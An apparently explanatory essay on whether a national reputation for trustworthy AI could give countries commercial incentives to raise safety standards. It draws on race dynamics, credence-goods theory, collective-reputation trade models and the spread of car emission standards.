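# Can a national reputation for trustworthy AI create competitive incentives to raise safety standards?

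## The claim that safety can be a country's selling point

A country's reputation for trustworthy AI is what buyers at home and abroad believe about the safety of its AI. Some officials and researchers argue that such a reputation is worth money. If customers prefer AI from places with strict rules, a government that tightens its rules helps its own companies sell, and other governments have a reason to do the same. The more common expectation is that companies and countries competing to build AI first have a motive to cut safety work, and that a government that slows its own developers may cause them to lose the market to foreign competitors.

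Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, made the commercial case for safety to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023. Matheny argued in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States could "make safety a differentiator for our AI industry", as it had been for early American aviation, cars and medicines. In this account, government involvement in standards and testing made products safer, which won consumers' trust and led to market leadership. AI firms were asking for oversight partly because it was good for business. Matheny also warned that a major AI accident could end the American lead, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power.

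Matheny was giving testimony rather than presenting research, and he gave no source for the history. His list of precedents also varied. The spoken version, which appears in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), keeps aviation and medicines but omits cars. Another witness that day, the algorithm auditor Rumman Chowdhury, agreed with the general idea and compared governance to brakes, which let a driver go faster. Dewey Murdick, who directed a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave a contrary example. American restrictions on satellite dealings with China shrank the US industry's market, while Japanese and European firms built satellites free of American rules and gained share. Those were security restrictions, not safety standards, so the case does not refute Matheny, but it shows that national rules can also drive customers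 away from a country's industry.

A more recent version of the argument leaves out ordinary consumers. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen expects "market premiums" for the country that first builds trusted ways to check AI. The premium would come from large buyers' requirements rather than brand, driven by government procurement rules, insurers' underwriting standards and company boards' worries about liability. Nguyen expects the market to split, with checked systems in hospitals and banks and unchecked ones nearly everywhere else. This claim is narrower than Matheny's and perhaps more plausible, though it means that rules create much of the demand for safety.

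### Race dynamics, and what a market might do about them

Race dynamics are the pressure on AI developers and states to cut safety work because being first brings a large reward. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this works. Two companies may both prefer to test their systems for another six months. If one skips the tests, it ships earlier and gets first pick of customers, data and researchers, which gives the other a reason to skip its tests too. They end up in about the same relative positions, with more dangerous products than either wanted. Economists call this a collective action problem, and formal models of AI races build on the same logic. This logic depends on a real advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues do not take for granted, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from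 its mistakes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 per cent chance that such competition would lead to catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if nobody took new precautions. These estimates are opinions, and there is no track record to check them against.

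Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had expected a higher ceiling to make people more careful, but the 60 and 90 per cent groups behaved alike, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. People tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind, but these findings are only suggestive because they come from exploratory analysis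 after the planned tests had failed. The game also had no customers, so caution could protect a player's winnings but not attract buyers.

The reputation argument adds buyers. Askell and colleagues at one point assume that companies know how safe their products are and that customers can find out too, either before they buy or from accidents afterwards. Under that assumption, customers who care about safety will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and an accident will hurt the company's reputation in addition to any damages it has to pay. A safety premium is the extra revenue a developer or country earns because buyers believe its AI is safer. Competition rewards a developer for taking more care if this premium exceeds what the developer loses by taking longer.

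Askell and colleagues doubt that this force is strong enough for AI on its own. Drug companies also gain from releasing products early, and the researchers credit regulation and liability, along with the market, for keeping them from a race to the bottom.

The national version of the argument brings in a government because, when the law makes every company in a country run the same tests, no developer can get ahead of a domestic rival by skipping them. Foreign rivals can still skip them, and AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so Askell and colleagues worry that national rules might lead governments to compete by being lax. They also note research in which competition between regulators raised standards, which is the outcome the reputation argument depends on.

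### The five links

For the bet to pay off, five things have to happen in order:

1. A government sets a safety standard and enforces it.
2. The country's AI becomes safer in fact.
3. Buyers come to believe that it is safer.
4. They act on the belief, by paying more or by choosing that country's AI over another's.
5. The gain is large enough to outweigh the rewards of moving first.

Matheny's sentence links the standard to market leadership but doesn't compare that benefit with what a less careful rival might earn by being early. The omission is more excusable here than it would be elsewhere, because the testimony describes the United States as already the leader, and a developer or country well ahead of its rivals gives up less by taking its time. A country trying to catch up faces a harder trade-off.

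A standard can improve safety without buyers noticing. The country then bears the cost with no commercial return, and its government will find the standard hard to defend. Buyers can also be convinced by a standard that does nothing, in which case the country earns a premium without making anyone safer, and the sales figures would not reveal the failure.

### What the buyer can see

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns only after purchase. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. In the usual example, a driver whose car runs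 again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Sellers do take advantage of this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were.

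AI safety is partly an experience good, which buyers can judge by using it, and partly a credence good, which they can't judge even after use. When a chatbot gets a date wrong or invents a court case, the user often finds out soon enough and relies on it less the next time. Rare dangerous failures are harder for customers to detect. Suppose one model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, and a better one does so once in ten million. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting such a failure with the worse model and about a 0.1 per cent chance with the better one. Nearly all firms of this size would see no such failure in a year with either model, so they couldn't tell from experience that one is ten times as dangerous as the other. A developer that handles a hundred million tasks a day on the worse model would have about a hundred such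 failures a day to find, if it looked. If the failure consists of helping another user plan an attack, the honest customer may never hear of it.

Waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn how safe an AI system is, as Askell and colleagues point out, when an accident might be irreversible. Markets can still discipline sellers of credence goods, but in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model this requires, among other conditions, that customers can verify what the seller provided or that a liability rule protects them from inadequate work. For rare AI failures, then, outside testing or the law has to discipline sellers, because buyers cannot judge the risk from their own experience.

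People learn little from experience even about how accurate AI systems are. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave people ten rounds of tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. People who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when poor systems were scarce and too much when they were common, and they improved only slightly with practice. Showing them each system's accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. This result is encouraging for efforts to inform buyers, but accuracy is one of the easier qualities to measure, and the experiment did not cover robustness or fairness, let alone catastrophic misuse.

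### Trust and trustworthiness

The links from actual safety to belief need separate attention because, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, people often do not trust what deserves trust. *What makes a Good Auditor?* distinguishes trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution they are judging. Pollsters can measure trust easily, but trustworthiness is much harder to establish because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. People make mistakes in both directions. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

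O'Neill observes that over twenty or thirty years, institutions raised their standards of accountability to become more trustworthy and therefore more trusted, but polls generally showed trust falling. She does not claim that the higher standards caused the decline in every case. Part of her explanation is that audits and reports, even good ones, often gave non-experts nothing they could use to decide whom to trust. This ought to worry any government with a plan like Matheny's, because a standard can improve safety without persuading buyers.

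Trust can also arise without any standard. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. They attribute much of the gap to decades in which new technology visibly improved daily life in China. The survey figures don't show which country's AI is safer, and they measure trust in AI in general, not foreign buyers' trust in Chinese or American products.

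*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses the term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. A reputation rewards real safety only to the extent that buyers' trust is calibrated. Otherwise, a country may be able to build its reputation more cheaply by advertising its systems than by testing them.

### What "trustworthy" covers

Trust is always trust in someone to do something, and "trustworthy" can mean many things when applied to AI. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides it into seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. NIST warns that these can conflict, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

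The government can also revise the list for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which contains the seven. In a presentation the following March, NIST (2026) listed several tasks, including research on whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. A model could pass this test of a foreign state's influence and still be very inaccurate.

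Four meanings of "trustworthy" matter most to a country selling AI. Reliability is the easiest to sell, since the buyer benefits directly and usually notices when it is missing. Privacy benefits the buyer too, but they may not learn of a leak for years, if ever.

Freedom from foreign control means that another government cannot read the customer's data, shape the system's answers or cut off the service. It depends at least as much on the supplier's government as on how well the product was tested. Strict testing does little to reassure a customer who fears the government that runs the tests. Nguyen makes a related point about China, arguing that its state certification speeds up sales at home but persuades few procurement officers in Europe. The essay offers no sales data to support this.

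Preventing large-scale harm, such as AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, is the hardest kind of safety to sell. Most of the damage would be external harm, which falls on people who neither bought nor sold the system and so is not reflected in its price. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar mismatch across AI risks generally. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

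A reputation for one of these qualities need not support a reputation for another, and the qualities sometimes conflict. A developer that keeps no record of conversations protects its customers' privacy but loses one way of catching a user who wants help with a weapon.

Matheny's recommendations to Congress covered several of the meanings. He recommended research on evaluating AI before release and resources for NIST, which could plausibly make a product more attractive to customers. To prevent misuse, he also recommended compulsory reporting of very large training runs, and federal contract terms requiring cloud providers to check the identity of clients before those clients trained large models. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems gains very little from knowing that the seller's cloud provider screened its other clients, so it has no obvious reason to pay extra for that screening.

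## How a shared national reputation changes what firms earn

When buyers know only which country a product comes from, a company that pays for extra safety work shares the credit with every seller in that country, including those that did no extra work. Economists call this a collective reputation, meaning that each firm's conduct affects how buyers judge the others. The theory explains how a law could raise the profits of the firms it restricts. That result depends on certain conditions about buyers, which hold only partly for AI.

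### Full cost, part of the benefit

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) presented the first formal model of shared reputation. A group has a shared reputation when outsiders can observe its members' individual records, but only imperfectly. If outsiders saw nothing of what each member did, no member would gain by behaving well, and if they saw everything, they would not need to judge anyone by the group.

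The main example in the 1993 working version is corruption. Employers give their most valuable work only to people they trust. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh what they could gain by cheating against the work they would lose if an employer found out. A clean record is worth protecting where most people are honest, because it wins trust. If most people cheat, employers suspect that people with clean records just haven't been caught, so staying honest brings little reward. The same society can settle into either state. Under some conditions, a single bad period moves it permanently from mostly honest to mostly cheating, and a short crackdown does not reverse the change. People who cheated in that period keep cheating because their records are already spoiled. Employers distrust everyone, so newcomers, who cannot win trust for years whatever they do, start to cheat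 as well.

Tirole's people are workers and officials rather than rival exporters, so the model is only an analogy for a country's AI industry. Winfree and McCluskey, in *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005), moved the idea to competing producers, with Washington State's apple growers in mind. In their model, N identical producers each sell a fixed amount, and buyers pay a price that depends on the group's past average quality. A grower who improves the fruit pays the whole cost of doing so but moves the average by only one Nth of the improvement. Everyone else gets the benefit of the higher price too. In the long run, quality settles where

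p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) × c′(q)

The left side is the extra price that a slightly better reputation R brings. On the right, c′(q) is the extra cost of slightly better quality, r is the rate at which producers discount future income, and s is the speed at which buyers learn. A larger number in the brackets means lower quality. If r/s is 0.1, that number is 1.1 for a single producer, 2 for ten producers and 11 for a hundred. Adding producers lowers quality more when producers are impatient and when buyers learn slowly. Both conditions would apply to AI developers who are in a hurry and sell to customers who rarely see a serious failure.

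Since the producers are identical, they would all earn more if they all supplied the quality that a single owner of the group would choose, but none will do so alone. Winfree and McCluskey conclude that an enforceable minimum standard at that level makes every producer better off. Earlier research had found that minimum standards could not raise producers' returns, but it either left out shared reputations or assumed that buyers could trace goods to the firm that made them.

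The apple growers show how hard the remedy can be to apply. The state's grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but mostly ignored taste, and the "Washington Apple" sticker guaranteed only where the fruit grew. The industry persuaded the legislature to restrict sales of the previous year's crop as fresh fruit after 1 October, but a packing company sued, and a county judge sided with it in September 2002. Price data from July 1996 to November 1999 suggested that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. That fits the theory, although four years of prices for one fruit cannot separate free-riding from other possible causes, such as a change in taste. The grading system is perhaps the more useful warning for AI, because growers met a standard that measured the wrong things.

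### One country sets a floor

Exports let buyers compare sellers from different countries. In *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009) modeled what happens when several countries sell the same kind of product and one of them regulates. Buyers know which country an item comes from and learn from experience how good that country's exports are on average, but they cannot tell which firm made the item.

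Each buyer values quality at θ per unit, so a product with reputation R and price p gives a net benefit of θR − p. Prices adjust until buyers are indifferent between countries. Firms in a country whose reputation is one unit better can therefore charge θ more.

A firm chooses how much to produce and how good to make it. Suppose there are n firms in its country, all the same size. If one of them raises its quality k by a small amount, the national average rises by one nth of that amount, and the price it receives goes up by θ/n for each unit of improvement. Its own cost per item goes up by c′(k). It stops improving when the two are equal:

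θ/n = c′(k)

A country with more exporters therefore sells worse products at lower prices, and each of its firms earns less.

If θ = 12 and an item of quality k costs c(k) = k² to make, then c′(k) = 2k. A country's only exporter chooses quality 6, because 12 = 2 × 6. With three exporters, each chooses quality 2, because 12/3 = 2 × 2. Each item is then worth 24 to the buyer and costs 4 to make, a surplus of 20.

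All three firms would do better at quality 5. Each item would be worth 60 and cost 25, a surplus of 35, and if world output stayed the same, the firms would keep the whole gain of 15 per item. But if one firm moves to 5 alone, its costs rise by 21 per item, while the national average rises only from 2 to 3. Its price therefore rises by 12 and its profit falls by 9 per item, while its two domestic competitors each earn 12 more per item without improving their own quality. A legal minimum quality of 5 removes this problem by making all three move together.

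McQuade and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 3.3) that if one country imposes a binding minimum standard and the others do not, output and profits rise for its exporters and fall for unregulated exporters elsewhere. The regulated firms earn more on each item, so they produce more. As world supply grows, sellers everywhere have to give buyers a better deal. Unregulated exporters have to cut their prices because the quality of their goods has not changed. Buyers gain whether they choose the regulated country's better goods or the cheaper goods from elsewhere.

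The size of the shift depends on how readily new customers come into the market. For a simple case, suppose there are two countries, A and B, with three exporters each, and that selling one more item worldwide requires giving every buyer one more unit of net benefit. (McQuade and colleagues use a curve that steepens as sales grow; a straight line keeps the arithmetic short and the direction the same.) A fairly mild floor of 2.5 produces these figures:

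| | Quality | Cost per item | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor in either country | 2 | 4 | 6.86 | 2.86 | 8.2 |
| Floor in A only: A's firms | 2.5 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 5 | 25 |
| Floor in A only: B's firms | 2 | 4 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Same floor in both countries | 2.5 | 6.25 | 9.64 | 3.39 | 11.5 |

The theorem covers one country acting alone, but the same equations show that if B copies A's floor, its firms' profits rise from 1.6 to 11.5. A's lead disappears, though its firms still earn more than they did before either country regulated. In this example, each government gains by tightening its floor towards 6, whatever the other does. Competition here pushes standards up without any agreement between the governments, as Matheny and others hope it will in AI.

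Exporters have an incentive to raise the quality floor only up to 6. With world output held fixed, the surplus per item is 35 at quality 5, 36 at quality 6 and, at quality 10, back to its starting level of 20. Each increase beyond 6 reduces what exporters earn. The theorem therefore applies only to floors below the quality that a lone national exporter would choose. That limit is based entirely on θ, what the buyer will pay, so it doesn't account for any harm to third parties.

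### Other ways to get the same result

A government could also try to reduce the number of exporters, n. In the example, merging three exporters into one national champion would raise quality from 2 to 6 without any standard. Earlier research recommended mergers or export quotas for this reason. In a later version of the paper, Salant, McQuade and Winfree (2016) found that when the exporting country is large enough to affect world prices, mergers and quotas can reduce exporters' profits and leave all consumers worse off, while a minimum standard in one country still helps both exporters and consumers.

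Telling buyers more about who made the product is a stronger alternative to the floor. McQuade and colleagues show that if a labelling programme lets buyers sort the same firms into smaller groups, quality, output and profit rise at every firm. In the example, if buyers could tell the three exporters apart, each would choose quality 6. This is better than the mild floor achieves, and no official has to work out the right number. A floor below 6 would then change nothing, and a floor above 6 would cut profits. The commercial case for a national standard in this model therefore depends on buyers being able to identify the country but not the firm.

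The same paper gives a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for regulation. The US Department of Justice objected to minimum standards for Michigan tart cherries because it feared that growers would use them to restrict supply. McQuade and colleagues think the department overlooked the benefit to quality, but they accept its reasoning for a market where buyers do not care about quality. In such a market, a standard raises every firm's costs, output falls, and under some demand conditions prices rise enough that all the firms profit. Matheny told Congress that AI firms wanted oversight partly because it was good for business. Oversight may be good for their business even if no customer would pay extra for safety.

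In these models, every exporter obeys the floor, and no firm can pass its goods off as coming from somewhere else. Both conditions require enforcement. McQuade and colleagues mention that European customs officers seized and destroyed thousands of bottles of false Champagne over four years. *A Way to Fix the "One Bad Apple" Dilemma* (Dolan, 2016) describes weak enforcement in China's food industry. Only about 15,000 of China's some 400,000 makers of food and animal feed had the registration that made them eligible to export, yet more than a third of American imports from China came from unregistered firms. In 2007 the government executed the former head of its food and drug regulator for approving untested medicines in return for bribes. A country with a strict law but enforcement this weak would not have a floor in the sense of the theorem.

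### Countries stuck with a poor name

McQuade and colleagues compare settled outcomes and do not follow how a reputation changes over time. Cagé and Rouzet (2015), in *Improving “National Brands”*, study a country that starts with a bad reputation. Firms in their model have a fixed quality, which foreign buyers discover gradually. A new exporter receives the price that its country's reputation justifies. As more buyers purchase from the firm or hear about it from others, more of its sales bring a price that matches its true quality.

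In a numerical example from the 2014 working version, making an item costs 1.2 plus half its quality, so production is worthwhile only at quality 2.4 or more. With the same firms and buyers, the country's reputation can settle at either about 1.90 or about 2.48.

At a price of 1.90, a firm of quality 1.2 spends 1.80 to make an item, sells it at a profit of 0.10, and leaves before buyers learn how poor its goods are. A decent firm of quality 2.5 spends 2.45 and loses 0.55 on its first sale. It would make only 0.05 per item once buyers knew its quality, which would never repay the loss, so it stays out. An outstanding firm of quality 10 loses 4.30 at first but later makes 3.80 on each sale to an informed buyer, so the initial loss is worth taking. The country ends up exporting goods from its worst firms and a few of its best. Because the decent firms stay out, average quality remains low, and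 foreign buyers are right to expect little.

At a price of 2.48, good firms can enter the market without a severe loss. But bad firms also receive this higher price, and they stay until enough buyers discover that they are bad.

This difference explains why an export subsidy helps in the poor state and does harm in the good one. In the poor state, it reduces the early losses that keep decent firms away. It attracts some bad firms too, but they sell once and leave, while the decent ones stay for years and make up a growing share of the country's exports. Average quality rises, and so does the price every exporter gets. In the good state, the decent firms are already exporting, so the subsidy only pays bad firms to stay longer. Average quality falls, and the extra profits do not cover the cost to taxpayers.

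Helping only new exporters, the usual support for an infant industry, does worse than a permanent subsidy for all exporters, because bad firms are a larger share of newcomers than of survivors. Cagé and Rouzet instead suggest taxing firms when they start to export and, if necessary, rewarding those that last. They also consider advertising a country's image, as South Korea did with the 1988 Olympics. A small improvement in the image fades once buyers compare it with the goods, but one that lifts the country's reputation past a tipping point (about 2.23 in the example) brings in enough decent firms to make the new image true.

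A minimum standard keeps out firms that would sell once and disappear. Buyers can then expect more from an unfamiliar exporter, and firms with good products can afford to enter. Cagé and Rouzet cite Japan after the Second World War, when "Made in Japan" suggested cheap and shoddy goods. Government and industry set quality norms, and export cartels set product standards and guaranteed delivery schedules. In case studies, researchers credit these assurances with export growth, but Japan was changing in so many ways that the standards' own contribution is hard to isolate.

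In the working version, the country gives up the profits of the firms it excludes, so a standard can improve its reputation and still lower its income. The standard must also be high enough to move the country from one state to the other. If inspection costs too much at that level, a lower standard combined with a subsidy may be better. Inspection also requires officials who can see what buyers cannot. Cagé and Rouzet reject the ideal policies, such as verifiable quality audits, for cases where officials know no more than customers do.

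Race dynamics suggest that a leading AI country is best placed to slow down for safety work, but this model suggests that it has less to gain from a minimum safety standard if buyers already trust its exporters. A country with a poor reputation may have much more to gain, but it is also more likely to be behind, and so to feel that it has no time to spare.

### Do AI buyers see a country or a company?

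McQuade and colleagues contrast a Bic pen, whose maker the buyer knows, with a French brie, whose farm the buyer does not. The most advanced AI models are closer to the pen. A small number of developers make them and sell them under their own names. Large customers sign contracts with a developer they have chosen, so they have little need to judge it by other firms from its country. This matches the country in the worked example where buyers can tell exporters apart. There, a national minimum standard never raises profits, and it reduces them if it is set high enough.

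Costs also differ from those in the trade model, where better quality adds to the cost of every item sold. Much of the cost of safety testing comes before release and depends little on how many customers an AI model later serves. A large developer can spread that cost over many sales, which gives the best-known companies another reason to invest in safety without help from a national brand.

A company's reputation is a poor guide to the risk of rare, severe failures, because most customers never see one. In the trade model, the minimum standard raises prices because buyers notice that goods are better. Where buyers cannot notice the improvement, they would have to trust the law or the test itself.

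A famous company can still benefit from its country's name. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, point out that Volkswagen advertises "the power of German engineering" despite having a strong brand of its own. In their model, sharing a name can also increase effort. A firm with an excellent record of its own has little reason to keep investing, since one more good result hardly changes anyone's opinion. Under a shared name, buyers remain less certain about the firm, so each result continues to matter. Free-riding outweighs this effect in the long run, so a shared name works best for firms that care mainly about the near future. Winfree and McCluskey's equation implies the opposite, that impatience makes sharing more harmful. The results differ because of what each model leaves out, and neither model was built with AI in mind, so it would be rash to assume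 that AI developers focused on the near future gain from a national brand.

The best companies may prefer to leave the group anyway. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) finds that pooling producers under one name can raise total quality, but that the producers who can supply quality at the lowest cost always do better alone. Without compulsory membership or payments between members, the group tends to fall apart. The paper's main analysis covers markets where buyers hear mostly good news, such as prizes and expert recommendations. News about AI safety is mostly bad, so the details may not carry over, but the best firm would probably still be tempted to promote its own name rather than its country's. A government that requires developers to meet a standard can hardly stop customers from knowing which developer they are buying from.

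Freedom from foreign control depends on the country, even if the company is famous. Companies do not free-ride on each other here, because the relevant conduct is the state's, and a minimum standard for companies does not restrain the state.

Small vendors fit the theory much better. A foreign clinic choosing software to write up patient notes may never have heard of any of the sellers. *Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) shows why a shared name can be valuable to such firms. A small firm has so few customers that even a good record convinces hardly anyone, so it may not be worth paying for quality. Under a common label, buyers can draw on the experience of every member's customers. If the group can detect and expel members who skimp, the incentive to invest in quality grows with every firm that joins. Otherwise, the incentive grows only until the group reaches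 a certain size, beyond which free-riding outweighs the benefit of adding members. The paper cites a study of Italian wine in which a brand's reputation improved with the number of bottles it sold and declined with the number of producers who shared it.

A national AI label could cover hundreds or thousands of vendors, which is probably too many unless a regulator can remove offenders. A narrower label, such as one for a country's medical software, would cover fewer vendors and give buyers more information.

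Products that one firm builds on another firm's model are harder to classify, because both firms determine how safe they are. Nocke and Strausz (2022), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, analyse this arrangement in franchising, where customers are satisfied only if both the central company and the local outlet make an effort. After an undercover report on dirty Burger King outlets in Cologne in 2014, German customers blamed the whole chain. Pooling the outlets' records puts pressure on the central company, because evidence from all of them reveals a good deal about that company. It weakens the pressure on each outlet, whose own conduct barely affects the common record. A shared brand can still work if it is not too large and if the outlets' share of revenue exceeds their share of the cost of effort.

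If a model developer takes the place of Burger King and software vendors take the place of the outlets, the first effect depends on customers knowing whose model they are using, and many may not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the developer faces no liability or direct loss of reputation when something goes wrong. The vendors bear all those losses and can pay the developer for additional safety training, so the developer cares about safety only as far as the vendors will pay for it. That assumption is strong for a well-known developer, though reasonable for a model that a vendor has relabelled as its own.

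A minimum safety standard can also fail if it applies to only one of the two companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that does the first part of the safety work and a specialist that then adapts the product. A weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer has less reason to do safety work if it knows the specialist must bring the product up to the legal minimum. Suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer. A country that regulates its own vendors but not the foreign developer of the underlying model could face this problem.

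Such products also lack a clear national origin. If a German company sells hospital software that runs on an American model, buyers may credit or blame Germany, the United States or neither. The trade model requires every product to come from one country that buyers can identify.

Buyers may not judge AI by its country of origin. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that customers can see a firm's or the whole industry's reputation more easily than a particular product's quality, and that careless firms can free-ride on their competitors' higher standards. It discusses the possibility of an AI equivalent of the 1979 American nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and suggests that insurers could vouch for individual developers. Several insurers and start-ups already sell AI insurance, but it is too early to know whether this makes developers more careful.

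If buyers do judge the industry as one group, a national floor gives foreign firms an advantage over domestic ones, the opposite of what the government intended. All sellers receive the same price, whatever country they are in. When one country tightens its rules, the average quality of AI improves a little and the price rises for every firm, but only the regulated firms pay for the improvement.

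## How strict rules spread through export markets, from car emissions to AI

Strict rules can also spread through trade, regardless of what buyers believe. A company that wants to sell in a country with a strict rule has to meet it, even if no customer there has asked for it. The political scientist David Vogel described this process in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it the California effect, after the state whose limits on car exhaust other American states later matched.

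### Why an exporter would ask for stricter rules at home

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, explain how one country's limit on car emissions can spread to the countries that export cars to it. A large, rich country limits the pollution from new cars and, as World Trade Organization rules allow, turns away imports that exceed the limit. Foreign carmakers must redesign their cars or give up those sales. A firm that redesigns could keep selling the older, dirtier model at home, but it saves on design and production by building one clean model for everyone. The clean model costs more to make, though, and at home it competes with cheaper cars from firms that don't export. The exporter therefore has a reason to ask its own government for the same limit, because its domestic rivals would lose their price advantage and, having no experience with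 cleaner engines, would probably pay more to comply.

German carmakers were in this position in the 1980s. They sold many cars in the United States and already knew how to meet American limits. Worry about acid rain had made tighter European limits popular in Germany, and the government supported them more strongly because the carmakers were ready to meet them. The new limits gave German firms an advantage over some European competitors, at least for a while. As Saikawa (2013) recounts in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Germany and Britain, both large car exporters, had earlier proposed that Europe adopt the American standards of 1970, but France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the proposal.

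An exporter facing a strict foreign rule has to decide whether to stay in that market and, if so, what to sell everywhere else. Suppose compliance costs $200 million a year. The firm will pay that to keep a market that earns it $1 billion a year, but it will abandon one that earns it $50 million. Now suppose it stays, and sells Q cars a year outside the strict market. The cleaner engine adds c to the cost of each car, buyers elsewhere will pay s extra for it, and keeping a separate dirty model in production costs F a year. The firm sells only clean cars if

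F > (c − s) × Q

If F is $250 million, Q is 2 million and buyers elsewhere pay nothing extra, a single model is cheaper when the engine adds $100 to the cost of each car, or $200 million in total. It is not cheaper when the engine adds $200 per car, or $400 million. A reputation for clean cars affects this choice only by changing s. That can decide a close case, but the rule can spread even if s is zero.

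### Rules about products and rules about factories

Trading up suits product standards, which concern the thing sold. A limit on exhaust fumes applies to every car that enters the country, wherever it was built. A process standard, which concerns how a firm makes something, usually applies only within the country that sets it. If a country limits smoke from its car factories, foreign factories can emit as much as before and still sell cars there. The rule raises costs only for domestic producers, and a company with plants in several places can move production to wherever the rules are weaker. Perkins and Neumayer accept that the case for a race to the bottom is more persuasive for process standards.

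A major importing country's product rules can change how foreign factories operate. When Germany, then the leading buyer of Indian leather goods, restricted certain chemicals, the Indian government responded by banning their production and import.

### What the car studies found

By 1976, only the United States and Japan had adopted comprehensive emission standards, meaning limits strict enough to require a catalytic converter. Saikawa counts 46 countries with such standards by 2000 and 67 by 2009, 36 of them developing countries. Only European Union members had an international obligation to adopt the standards, and no country has repealed them.

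To find out why car emissions standards spread, Saikawa analysed 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 and estimated each country's chance of adopting its first comprehensive standard in a given year. Countries were more likely to adopt one when a larger share of their car exports went to places with standards. They were also more likely to do so when their exporters were less secure against competitors, meaning that those exporters sold to few markets and supplied small shares of those markets' imports. The first result implies that moving ten percentage points of a country's car exports to regulated markets raised its odds of adoption in the following year by about 20 per cent. The absolute change was modest, because adoption occurred in only about 1 per cent of the country-years in the data.

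The analysis controlled for income, foreign aid, EU membership and several other influences. Saikawa used carbon dioxide emissions from transport as a proxy for pollution from a country's own traffic, and found no clear effect. Interviews with 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors in China in 2008 and 2009 support the account of lobbying. Firms that had the technology pressed the government to adopt European limits, and it did so in 2000 despite strong opposition from domestic firms without the technology. The government also wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, so exporters were pushing for something it already favoured.

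Perkins and Neumayer examined how strict the standards were as well as whether a country had any. They graded up to 147 countries, excluding rich countries and the EU, from 0 for no standard (or a very weak one) to 4 for the equivalent of the EU's Euro 4 limits. In a comparison of countries in 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in exports to strict markets went with 90.2 per cent higher odds of having a standard one step stricter. The same rise in foreign investment in the car industry went with 44.7 per cent higher odds. Foreign carmakers might raise standards much as exporters do, because they bring cleaner technology with them and want local competitors to have to match it.

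The evidence on exports is stronger than the evidence on investment. When Perkins and Neumayer tracked countries from 1993 to 2008, the link with exports held up in every version of the analysis, while the link with investment never reached statistical significance. They had expected this because the investment data had many gaps, which they filled with zeros. But the investment result also disappeared from the 2008 comparison once they controlled for a country's general openness to trade and investment.

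Neither study was an experiment. A government that wants to build a modern car industry may seek foreign customers and tighten its standards as parts of the same plan. Comparing each country with itself over time only partly removes this problem. The studies also cover the same industry over overlapping periods, so they are not two independent confirmations of a general law.

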